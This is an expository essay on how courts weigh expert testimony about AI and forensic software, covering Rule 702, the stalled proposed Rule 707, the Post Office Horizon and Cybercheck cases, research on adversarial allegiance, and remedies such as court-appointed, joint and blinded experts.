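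The *Daubert* case went back to the Ninth Circuit, which ruled again in 1995. It gave weight to whether the experts' opinions came from research they had done independently of the lawsuit, because a scientist who reached a conclusion before any lawyer was paying is less likely to have shaped it for a client. Experts who did their research for the litigation could still testify if they had other objective support, such as peer-reviewed publication, or if they could explain exactly what they had done and point to an outside source that supported the method. The families' experts did not meet this standard, and the company won.

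This reasoning deals better with research done for a lawsuit than with research done to sell a product. A vendor that tested its software two years before the patient sued would pass easily, even though it already had a strong reason to want a good result. The court also noted that some forensic fields, such as fingerprint analysis, do much of their work for the courtroom, so a link to litigation counts less against them. That allowance is fair for a police laboratory but harder to justify for a company that sells crime-solving software, because success in court helps it find customers.

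The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made the judge's duty more explicit. The side offering an expert must now show the judge that the rule's requirements are more likely than not met, including that the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury. If a judge thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the vendor's study used enough data, the judge should exclude the opinion based on it. Before the amendment, some judges would have let the jury hear the opinion and decide.

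### Where a financial interest counts

Rule 702 requires an expert to be qualified and the opinion to be reliable, but doesn't require the expert to be impartial. Judges therefore usually treat an expert's pay or shares as a reason for the jury to give the evidence less weight, rather than a reason to exclude it. In *Tagatz v. Marquette University* (1988), a professor suing his employer for discrimination testified as his own statistical expert. The appeals court allowed it because whoever decided the facts could take such an obvious conflict into account. The Third Circuit was similarly unconcerned that TrueAllele's founder had written most of the peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele.

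Courts have good reasons to let experts with a financial interest testify. A biased expert can still be right, and because each side normally pays its own experts, a strict rule against such interests would leave few witnesses and often exclude the people who understand a product best. Judges would also have to decide which witnesses were honest, which is normally the jury's job.

One objection is that jurors may discount a biased expert's evidence too little, as people did with advice in the coin-jar experiment. Telling them about the chief scientist's shares also won't reveal any studies the vendor left unpublished. Most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, so a defendant may plead guilty because of a software report that no jury weighs.

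Lawyers' ethics rules generally forbid paying an expert witness a fee that depends on the outcome of the case, but ownership can create much the same incentive. Suppose a founder owns 40 percent of a company worth $50 million, and a public finding that its product is unreliable would halve the company's value. The founder would lose $10 million, so a fixed fee of $5,000 for testifying would hardly matter. When the founder's word is the main evidence of reliability, a judge can account for this incentive by asking for stronger outside support, without excluding the founder as a witness.

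### Gareth Jenkins and the Horizon system

The British Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu built and maintained. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches where Horizon showed money missing. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, so defendants had to find a fault in a system they could not inspect.

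Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, supplied witness statements for several prosecutions and testified at the trial of Seema Misra in October 2010. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon records and received only some of them. Their expert, Charles McLachlan, suggested ways Horizon might have failed, but Jenkins rejected them. Jenkins discussed one known fault, from a branch in Falkirk, but said it did not explain Misra's losses. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. A Post Office lawyer wrote afterwards that he hoped the result would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

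About two weeks before the trial, Jenkins wrote an internal note about another fault, which could make a discrepancy disappear from a branch's records but not from the Post Office's. This fault was in a newer version of Horizon that Misra had never used, so it could not have caused her losses. But the jury was deciding how far to trust Fujitsu's accounting software, and might well have wanted to know about the fault.

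In July 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants investigating Horizon for the Post Office, reported two faults in the newer version that had affected 76 branches. A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, gave it confidential written advice. Jenkins had known about both faults but had not mentioned them in statements he signed for prosecutions in 2012 and 2013. Clarke concluded that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert witness and that his credibility was "fatally undermined". He advised the Post Office not to use Jenkins as an expert again and warned that it had breached its own duties as a prosecutor.

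The Post Office stopped using Jenkins but did not tell Misra about the advice, which her lawyers saw only in late 2020. By then a High Court judge had found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others in April 2021.

Jenkins testified to the public inquiry over four days in June 2024, while police were investigating him for possible perjury. He said nobody had explained an expert's duties to him and he had thought his job was to answer the Post Office's questions. He had left out faults that he believed Fujitsu had fixed or that had not affected the branch in question. He said he had got trapped into doing things he shouldn't have done, but not intentionally.

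Some of this is plausible, since Duncan Atkinson, a barrister whom the inquiry asked to review the prosecutions, was very critical of how the Post Office had instructed Jenkins. Still, an engineer does not need legal training to see that a statement about a system's reliability could mislead people if it leaves out known faults. An employee is also badly placed to decide alone which faults in the employer's system are irrelevant.

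The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could produce errors, yet the Post Office falsely maintained that the system's data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The volume deals mainly with the harm people suffered and with compensation, and leaves responsibility for Jenkins's evidence to a later part of the report.

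Asking Jenkins only about his pay would probably not have exposed the problem, because he was an ordinary salaried employee and nobody has shown that he earned a bonus for convictions. But his employer, Fujitsu, had a very large contract to protect. Asking him about every fault Fujitsu knew of would have been much more useful, especially if the defence could have checked his answer against the company's records.

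### Cybercheck and its founder

Adam Mosher had a more direct interest in the product he defended. He founded Global Intelligence, the Canadian company that makes Cybercheck. The software searches public online data and reports where a suspect's devices have been, sometimes placing them near a killing when it happened. In 2024, NBC News reported that almost 300 agencies had used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases, according to prosecutors in a New York case.

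Mosher testified for the prosecution in murder cases in Akron, Ohio, and put Cybercheck's accuracy at more than 90 percent. That figure means little without an explanation of what he counted. If it means that Cybercheck wrongly places one innocent person in ten at the scene, and detectives check 50 people who were all elsewhere, the software will implicate about five of them. Measuring its accuracy requires knowing where people really were. Wired reported in 2024 that Cybercheck did not keep the data behind its findings, so a defence expert could not simply check them.

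The best-known challenge came from Donald Malarcik, a lawyer for Phillip Mendoza, whom Akron prosecutors had charged with murder. Cybercheck had produced two nearly identical reports on Mendoza, one placing him near the scene on the day of the killing and the other on a later date. A typing error might explain the different dates, but nobody outside the company could be sure without the underlying data.

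Defence lawyers also accused Mosher of lying under oath about his expertise and about when and where he had testified before. Part of the dispute was over Canadian cases in which he said he had given expert evidence. The lawyers had clients to defend, but past testimony is one of the easiest parts of an expert's record to check. In federal court, a hired expert in a civil case has to list all testimony from the previous four years, and a similar rule now covers criminal cases. These rules did not apply to the Akron cases, which were in state court.

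Judges disagreed about Cybercheck. Mosher's evidence reached juries in Akron, but a New York judge excluded the software because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. An Ohio judge blocked a Cybercheck analysis after Mosher refused to disclose how the software worked, which the company treated as proprietary. In some other cases, prosecutors dropped the evidence after defence lawyers challenged it. Judges could exclude the evidence without deciding whether Mosher was honest, because he had not given them enough information to test it. This is a better approach than relying on a jury to guess the effect of his ownership.

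### Proposed Rule 707

Mosher at least had to answer questions. But a police officer could type a question into a program, print the answer and bring it to court without knowing how the program works. Rule 702 covers an expert's opinion that relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when no expert witness presents the output. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

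The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the version it published in August 2025, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if the same evidence would fall under that rule when given by a human witness. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

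The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Furman counts three that supported the rule as written, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it.

Several critics thought Rule 707 unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Testimony in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) described the problem the rule addresses as improbable, since a party would take a risk by offering AI output without an expert. The Justice Department would also prefer not to have the rule, and thinks judges can already demand an expert when they need one.

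Federal public defenders replied that they were already seeing such evidence, and gave phone-extraction software as an example. A plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but if a program then analyses the messages and infers the key contacts, it is doing an expert's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without any check under Rule 702. The defenders and Roth have the better argument on whether this gap exists, but it is less clear how often parties use it.

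Other critics objected to the rule's scope. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a national bar association, called the rule overly broad. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, wanted it to also cover machine evidence presented with an expert, because experts can build bias into a model. Bexis cites an expert whose statistical model would have given a significant result from any data. Rule 702 already applies to such experts, but the example shows that having an expert does not guarantee reliable evidence.

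Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the proposed rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Several comments raised a similar concern that setting conditions for admitting AI evidence without an expert might look like permission to leave the expert out.

The committee responded with a new draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

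Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether somebody has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. They should also consider whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether those bodies and the opposing side have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless an expert can describe the system's training and show that its error rate is low. The scan software would probably need that exception, because its developers may be unable to explain why it missed a particular tumour.

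On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to study the new draft further instead of publishing it for comment. The Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees, took no action on the rule at its 3–4 June meeting and sent it back for revision and study, according to Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

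The advisory committee planned to discuss the draft with technologists and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting in Boston on 15 October (PolicyRisk, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). It wanted advice on how to define AI, how parties can prove that AI output is reliable, and whether courts need the rule at all. A separate draft on deepfakes was also on the agenda. The meeting does not seem to have saved the AI draft. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

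### Whether the rule would favour developers' witnesses

The new draft would probably lead parties to rely more on developers' own experts, at least for secret or very new systems. Someone has to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and often only the developer's staff can. It is also cheaper and faster for a prosecutor to call a company founder who has testified about the product twenty times than a university scientist who would need months of access to study it.

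The factors in the note would instead favor a party with an independent evaluation, giving developers who want courts to accept their products a reason to let outsiders test them. The strength of that incentive depends on whether judges insist on independent testing. If they treat it as one optional factor among many, a confident founder's testimony may be enough for a court to accept the product.

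Another problem with the draft is that it may not require the expert to testify. Roth assumed that a party could sometimes "provide" an expert through a written statement, because parties in *Daubert* hearings sometimes use them. The note also accepts that once a judge has admitted the output, the party might present it to the jury without an expert. A developer could therefore write one statement about its software, and prosecutors could submit it in hundreds of cases without jurors ever hearing from the person who vouched for the output.

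This would undermine the main argument for leaving financial interest to the jury, which is that jurors can watch the other side's lawyer question the witness about it. LCJ, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, asked the conference in its letter *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether AI evidence can be meaningfully tested at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The committee has considered a version that would require an expert at trial as well, but its members preferred the more flexible one.

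A modest change would deal with most of this. If the only expert works for the developer or owns part of it, the judge could require that expert to appear in person before the jury and require test results from somebody else. The court could still use the developer's knowledge, and the jury could judge the witness for itself.

Bellin's article proposes using the law of hearsay, which restricts second-hand statements because the court can't question whoever made them. The committee doubts that this law applies, since nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But the impossibility of cross-examining the system is also a good reason to have somebody who knows it available for questioning.

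### Questions for a developer's witness

A lawyer for the patient could ask the scan vendor's chief scientist the following questions, preferably before the trial. Federal rules require a hired expert in a civil case to provide a detailed written report, but an employee who does not regularly testify is often exempt, so the lawyer may have to ask for information the report would have included. The questions about role and money come first because the answers help the court judge the technical answers, and the last question provides a way to check those technical answers.

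1. Role. "Are you giving facts, expert opinion or both, and who told you what to cover?" The witness should be able to produce written instructions, identify which parts of the testimony are opinion, and confirm that nobody asked for unfavourable facts to be left out. If the witness doesn't know whether the testimony is expert opinion, as Jenkins said of himself, the judge should settle this before going any further.

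2. Pay. "What do you earn from the company and for this case, and could any of it change with the result?" A good answer gives amounts and covers salary, fees and bonuses. No payment should depend on the verdict or on what the witness says.

3. Ownership. "What shares, options, patents or royalties do you and your household have, and what would happen to their value if this court found the product unreliable?" The witness should give a figure, or at least a range. A large stake does not make the testimony false, but the court should then rely less on anything that only the witness can confirm.

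4. Known faults. "What faults had the company recorded by the date of this scan, in any version, and which have you left out of your evidence?" The answer should be a dated list with a reason why each fault could or could not have affected the patient's scan. The lawyer should ask for the fault log itself, since the witness may have an honest but mistaken view of what is relevant. "None" is a surprising answer for any complicated software.

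5. Tests by others. "Who outside the company has tested this version, on what cases, and what went wrong?" The witness should name the testers, say who paid them, and hand over the unfavourable results as well as the good ones. For any accuracy figure, the witness should explain how many cases it covers and how the testers knew the right answers. The lawyer should also get a list of the witness's earlier testimony and check it against court records.

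6. Access for the other side. "Can our expert run the same version on our own scans, see the records behind this result and tell the court what happened?" The answer should be yes, with a date early enough to do the work before trial. A vendor may reasonably ask for a court order to protect its secrets. If it refuses access even with that protection, the judge should be very reluctant to accept the chief scientist's word that the software is reliable.

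## Weighing rival experts

After the patient's lawyer questions the vendor's chief scientist, the patient will probably need an expert too. Suppose the chief scientist says the software misses 5 percent of tumours and the patient's expert says 15 percent. Jurors might assume that the two biases cancel out and that the truth is about 10 percent.

Two experts who give different error rates could both be drawing on the same study. Suppose the software missed 20 tumours in 400 patients, or 5 percent. Sixty of those patients had scarred lungs, as the patient in the lawsuit does, and the software missed 9 of their tumours, or 15 percent. Both experts' figures are correct, but averaging them gives 10 percent, which is wrong both for the full group and for the patients with scarred lungs.

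Experts tend to choose figures that suit their side. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes research on experts who estimate whether sex offenders will reoffend. Defence experts tended to report scores in ways that suggested low risk and high uncertainty, while prosecution experts preferred high-risk comparison groups and longer time periods. The vendor's expert could similarly quote the figure for all patients and add that 60 patients are too few to establish whether the rate for scarred lungs is nearer 7 percent or 27 percent.

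The jury then has to decide which figure matters, even though it needed experts because it lacked the knowledge to decide. Dillon (2018) notes in *Expertise on Trial* that courts' inability to interpret scientific testimony has been a problem for nearly as long as they have routinely heard expert witnesses.

### How each side finds its expert

Suppose that only one qualified expert in twenty thinks 5 percent is the right figure for this patient. If the vendor interviews 20 experts at random, the chance that at least one of them holds this view is

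1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64,

or about 64 percent. With 60 interviews, it rises to 95 percent. A patient who could afford only three interviews would have a 14 percent chance of finding somebody with an equally rare opinion.

The jury sees one expert on each side, whatever the balance of opinion in the field, and it can't infer much about that balance from the vendor having found a supporter. A vendor that interviews 20 experts will almost certainly find a supporter if half the field agrees with it, but it still has about a 64% chance of finding one if only one expert in twenty agrees.

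*The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (Robertson, 2014) points out that experts have track records, so a competent lawyer can often pick a favourable one at the first attempt. It cites a study of doctors who frequently testified about birth injuries, in which only 21 percent came close to dividing their work evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. *Experts in the Courthouse* (Kaplan, 2005), a speech by a federal judge, describes referral firms that advertised a second expert in case the first disagreed with the lawyer. The law professor Jonah Gelbach has considered making each side disclose how many experts it consulted. This would expose an AI vendor that interviewed 20 experts, but not one that already knew which expert would favour it.

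Experts also choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly on average than the 140 who would work for either side or the court. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Most would work for anyone, so self-selection is probably only part of the problem.

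### Adversarial allegiance

Even an expert with no previous opinion may drift towards the side that hires them, a tendency psychologists call adversarial allegiance. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that studies of real cases cannot separate this effect from selection, in which each side hires experts who already favour it. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment by assigning the experts to sides themselves.

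*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers trained the experts in two scoring systems and brought them back three weeks later for what appeared to be ordinary paid work. A lawyer talked to each expert for about 15 minutes, telling half of them that the client was the prosecution and the other half that it was the defence. All the experts then scored the same three main case files. Only four of them guessed that it was an experiment.

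One of the scoring systems was the PCL-R, a 40-point checklist for psychopathy. In all three cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect size was 0.85, meaning the groups' averages differed by 0.85 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two groups scored alike.

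The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29 percent of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, which ordinary variation should produce less than 3 percent of the time. The effect was smaller on the other system, the Static-99, which relies less on judgement and more on facts such as past convictions. This suggests that the side hiring an expert would have less influence on a count of missed tumours than on a decision about whether software is "safe".

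The experiment is strong evidence that allegiance exists, because nobody had picked these experts for their views. It had no neutral group, though, so it cannot show whether one side moved or both did. The experts also worked only from files and did not expect to be cross-examined on their scores. Expecting that might have made them more careful. But a real expert may spend months with a legal team and earn far more than $400, which could make the effect larger.

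Allegiance may also depend on the evidence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a study of experts who evaluated a police interview with a child. Despite its title, the page reports that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed. Rival experts would probably agree about software that missed half of all tumours but disagree about closer cases.

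Asking experts whether they are biased is unlikely to help. When Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their results, people generally thought that some other kind of expert was vulnerable to bias. Older and younger experts, for example, blamed each other.

Choosing an expert at random would stop a party from shopping for a favorable opinion, but the expert could still end up siding with that party after joining its team. The factory auditors in Gujarat were in a better position because the plants they audited neither chose them nor paid them directly.

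### When only the developer's expert has full access

The vendor's expert may have tested the software on thousands of scans and read the whole fault log, while the patient's expert has had only 50 scans of patients with scarred lungs and tumours. If the software misses four of those tumours, the patient's expert will estimate a miss rate of 8 percent, with a 95 percent range from about 2 to 19 percent. That range includes both 5 percent and 15 percent, so an honest expert would have to admit that this test can't refute the vendor's figure. A jury could easily mistake the lack of data for a weak case.

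More skill would not solve this problem. The vendor's expert can also answer criticism by citing internal tests that nobody else has seen. A judge should therefore decide what the experts can examine before choosing any of the remedies below, because a neutral expert who sees only what the vendor selects may repeat the vendor's omissions. Both experts should work from the same version of the system, the same scans and the same fault log.

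### Court-appointed and joint experts

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a federal judge to appoint an expert, whom both sides can cross-examine. This largely removes the problem of parties choosing their own experts, but judges seldom do it. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports 431 responses to a survey of federal trial judges. Of those who answered the question, 87 percent thought such experts could be helpful in at least some cases, but only 20 percent of respondents had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done so only once. The survey is old, but *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) still described the practice as rare. Sidak is an economist whom Judge Richard Posner had appointed to assess damages in a patent case.

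The judges in the survey regarded appointing an expert as an extraordinary step, suitable only when the parties' evidence had left the judge unable to assess the facts. Parties rarely suggested it, and judges often recognised the need only just before trial. Paying the expert was another obstacle, especially if one party was poor. Judges had little trouble finding candidates, because they used their personal and professional contacts. This may work for doctors and accountants, but few judges will know an independent AI evaluator.

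Court-appointed experts strongly influenced the outcome, so their mistakes can do serious harm. In the scan case, a judge could appoint a radiologist and a statistician to measure how often the software misses tumours in scarred lungs. The patient's expert should still be able to check their work. Otherwise, if the vendor withheld some of its test results, the jury might treat an incomplete figure as the neutral answer.

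In civil cases in England and Wales, a court can direct the parties to share a single joint expert. Both sides can instruct the expert, and both are normally liable for the fee. If the expert charges £30,000, each side might pay £15,000 instead of paying £30,000 for its own expert. A party with a good reason to dispute the joint report can ask the court's permission to use another expert.

No experiment seems to have tested whether joint experts are more accurate. They are best suited to questions with an agreed method, such as how many tumours the software misses on a fixed set of scans. They are less suited to deciding whether a hospital should have used the software on scarred lungs, because competent doctors may disagree and the court would hear only one of them. A joint expert needs the vendor's records as much as a rival expert does, and may be less likely to notice gaps in them if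 nobody is paying a critic to look.

### Experts who give evidence together

Australian courts often hear rival experts at the same time, a practice lawyers call concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet first and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together, answering questions from the judge, the lawyers and sometimes each other. Peter McClellan, an Australian judge who favours the method, said you can feel "the release of the tension" in the process, according to the Expert Institute.

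Concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together, does not necessarily make them less biased, even if it makes the courtroom more relaxed. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and advanced doctoral students assess whether a defendant in a simulated case was responsible for a crime. Prosecution experts rated the defendant as much more responsible than defence experts did (effect size 1.87), and the researchers found no sign that concurrent evidence reduced the gap.

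However, the researchers had classified participants as prosecution or defence experts according to the views they already held, so the gap reflects selection as well as any allegiance. Only 48 of the original 93 participants completed the testimony stage, so the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

Concurrent evidence could still help a judge understand the dispute. The experts in the scan case might agree within minutes that 20 out of 400 and 9 out of 60 are both correct, leaving the judge to decide which figure applies to the patient. The method works badly if only the vendor's expert has read the fault log, because the patient's expert could not check the other expert's claims about it.

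Researchers who disagree sometimes design a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2025) explains that scholars otherwise tend to keep producing findings separately, without resolving their disagreement. Experts on AI could agree in advance on which scans to use, what counts as a missed tumour, and what result would change each of their minds. This would make it harder for either side to pick the most flattering figure afterwards.

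### Experts who do not know who is paying

Robertson proposes that experts give their opinions without knowing which side asked for them. A litigant pays an intermediary, which chooses an expert without bias, perhaps at random from a list of competent people. If the opinion is unfavourable, the litigant can keep it private and hire an ordinary expert instead. A litigant who uses a blinded opinion in court must disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question, so it can't buy ten and show the jury only the most favourable one.

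This could work very well if blinded experts are usually right. Suppose they are wrong 5 percent of the time, that each side commissions one, and that each side shows the jury only a favourable opinion. The blinded evidence points the wrong way only if both experts are wrong, which happens with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or in one case in 400. In about 90 percent of cases, only the side that is right has a favourable opinion. In the remaining 9.5 percent, both sides have one or neither does, so the blinded evidence does not help the jury.

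The calculation assumes that the experts make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same incomplete study from the vendor, they could make the same mistake, and the evidence could mislead the jury in as many as one case in 20.

Jurors seem to favor blinded experts. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which promotes the method, reports that using a blinded expert more than doubled a side's odds of winning. Doubling the odds would raise a 30 percent chance of winning to about 46 percent. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* found that mock juries deliberating as a group also considered blinded experts more credible, although other facts of the case still mattered.

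These studies show that blinded experts are persuasive, which gives litigants a reason to use them, but not that they are more accurate. Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, tested accuracy with an invented theft case that depended on a software tool's error rates. Ten percent of the people in a building had used a stairwell. The software correctly identified 99 percent of them but wrongly flagged 11 percent of everyone else. It flagged the defendant, and the question was how likely he was to have used the stairwell.

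Among 1,000 people, the software would flag 99 of the 100 who used the stairwell and 99 of the 900 who did not. The correct answer is therefore a 50 percent chance that a flagged person used the stairwell. The researchers got 580 responses, mostly from people with advanced degrees, and 88 percent of those who answered without help were wrong. People who had served as expert witnesses made larger errors on average than those who had not.

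Participants supposedly working for the prosecution made slightly larger errors than those working for the defence, but blinding had no clear advantage. This may be because the participants only filled in an online questionnaire and never met a lawyer, so they had little allegiance for blinding to remove. Some may also have misunderstood the question. Blinding cannot help an expert who doesn't know how to interpret an error rate, so any list of blinded experts should include only people who have passed a test of that skill.

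It is also harder to hide the client's identity from the expert in an AI dispute. An expert who receives the complete fault log will guess that it came from the vendor, while one who receives only a user manual and 50 scans will suspect that the client is the patient. To prevent this, the intermediary would have to send the same full set of records whichever side was paying, which is possible only if the vendor has handed them over.

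### Defendants who cannot afford an expert

A poor defendant facing AI evidence in a criminal case may have no expert. In its objections to the draft rule on AI evidence, the Justice Department told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that "very few litigants" can afford to hire an expert as a precaution. The department was worried about the burden on the party offering the evidence, but its point applies more strongly to a defendant who has to answer that evidence.

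Federal law allows courts to pay for experts when defendants can't, but that does not guarantee those experts access to information about the AI system. Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender's office in Idaho, told the committee that vendors often protect their training data and do not disclose how they validated their systems.

A New Jersey case over the DNA software STRmix shows how much work a serious challenge takes. According to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025), the state called seven witnesses, including the STRmix developer John Buckleton, and the defence called five. Even so, the 194-page brief describes the defence's review of the source code as limited and argues that a defendant's review can never replace independent validation. The brief is advocacy, but few defendants could mount a challenge even this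 extensive.

Public defenders could reduce the cost of expert testing by sharing it. If an expert needs 200 hours to test a program and charges $400 an hour, the bill is $80,000, or $800 each when split among 100 defendants facing the same version. Judges would have to write secrecy orders that let experts reuse findings in later cases, and the defenders would need to repeat some tests after each update. Legislators could also require the prosecution or the vendor to pay for the testing and let the defenders choose the expert.

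The Justice Department argues that a general validation of forensic software is "meaningless" because it does not test the conditions in a particular laboratory. This is a good reason to add a local check, but a fault in the software could affect every laboratory that uses it. A shared test could look for such faults, and each defendant's expert would then have the much smaller job of checking how the laboratory used the software.

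### Rival assessors outside court

Most decisions about AI are made outside court. When a hospital considers buying the scan software, the vendor presents its evidence and usually nobody argues the other side.

The hospital, or a group of hospitals sharing the cost, could pay an opposing assessor to make the strongest honest case against the software. An assessor hired to oppose the software would probably be too harsh, so the hospital should give little weight to a general conclusion that the product is unsafe. It should ask for evidence it can check, such as 30 scans on which the software missed a tumour that a biopsy later confirmed. The hospital should pay the assessor a fixed fee, because paying for each fault would encourage exaggeration. The vendor could then reply in writing, and the hospital might ask a third person to examine only the points still in dispute.

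Blinded commissioning could also work outside court. An intermediary would choose the assessor, who would not know whether the vendor, a hospital or a critic was paying. A specialist may still recognise the software at once, so the intermediary would also need to check the assessor's ties to the vendor, which matter whoever is paying. Robertson's disclosure rule should apply here too, so a vendor showing customers one blinded report would have to show them all the others.

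A simpler option is to hire two assessors who work separately and see each other's findings only after both have finished. If each finds 70 percent of faults and their misses are independent, together they will find 91 percent. The hospital can also use the overlap between their reports to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one assessor finds 12 real faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear in both reports. The second assessor has found half of the first one's faults. If that assessor finds half of all faults, the total is about

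(12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

The two have found 16 different faults between them, so about four probably remain.

That estimate is likely to be too low, because some faults are easier to find than others and both assessors will tend to find the easy ones. It will also be too low if both rely on the same vendor documents. The hospital can reduce this problem by giving them different starting points. For example, one could test the software on the hospital's own scans while the other works through the vendor's fault log and validation data.

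When the assessors disagree, they could exchange their reasoning in writing before either revises a conclusion. Wong and colleagues tried this with a panel of 12 people with doctorates who did not know one another's identities. Ten solved the stairwell problem alone, and all 12 had the right answer after reading one another's arguments. But other participants who were given only the panel's answer still made estimates that were wrong by about 30 percentage points on average. The hospital should therefore ask both assessors for their reasoning and data as well as their verdicts.
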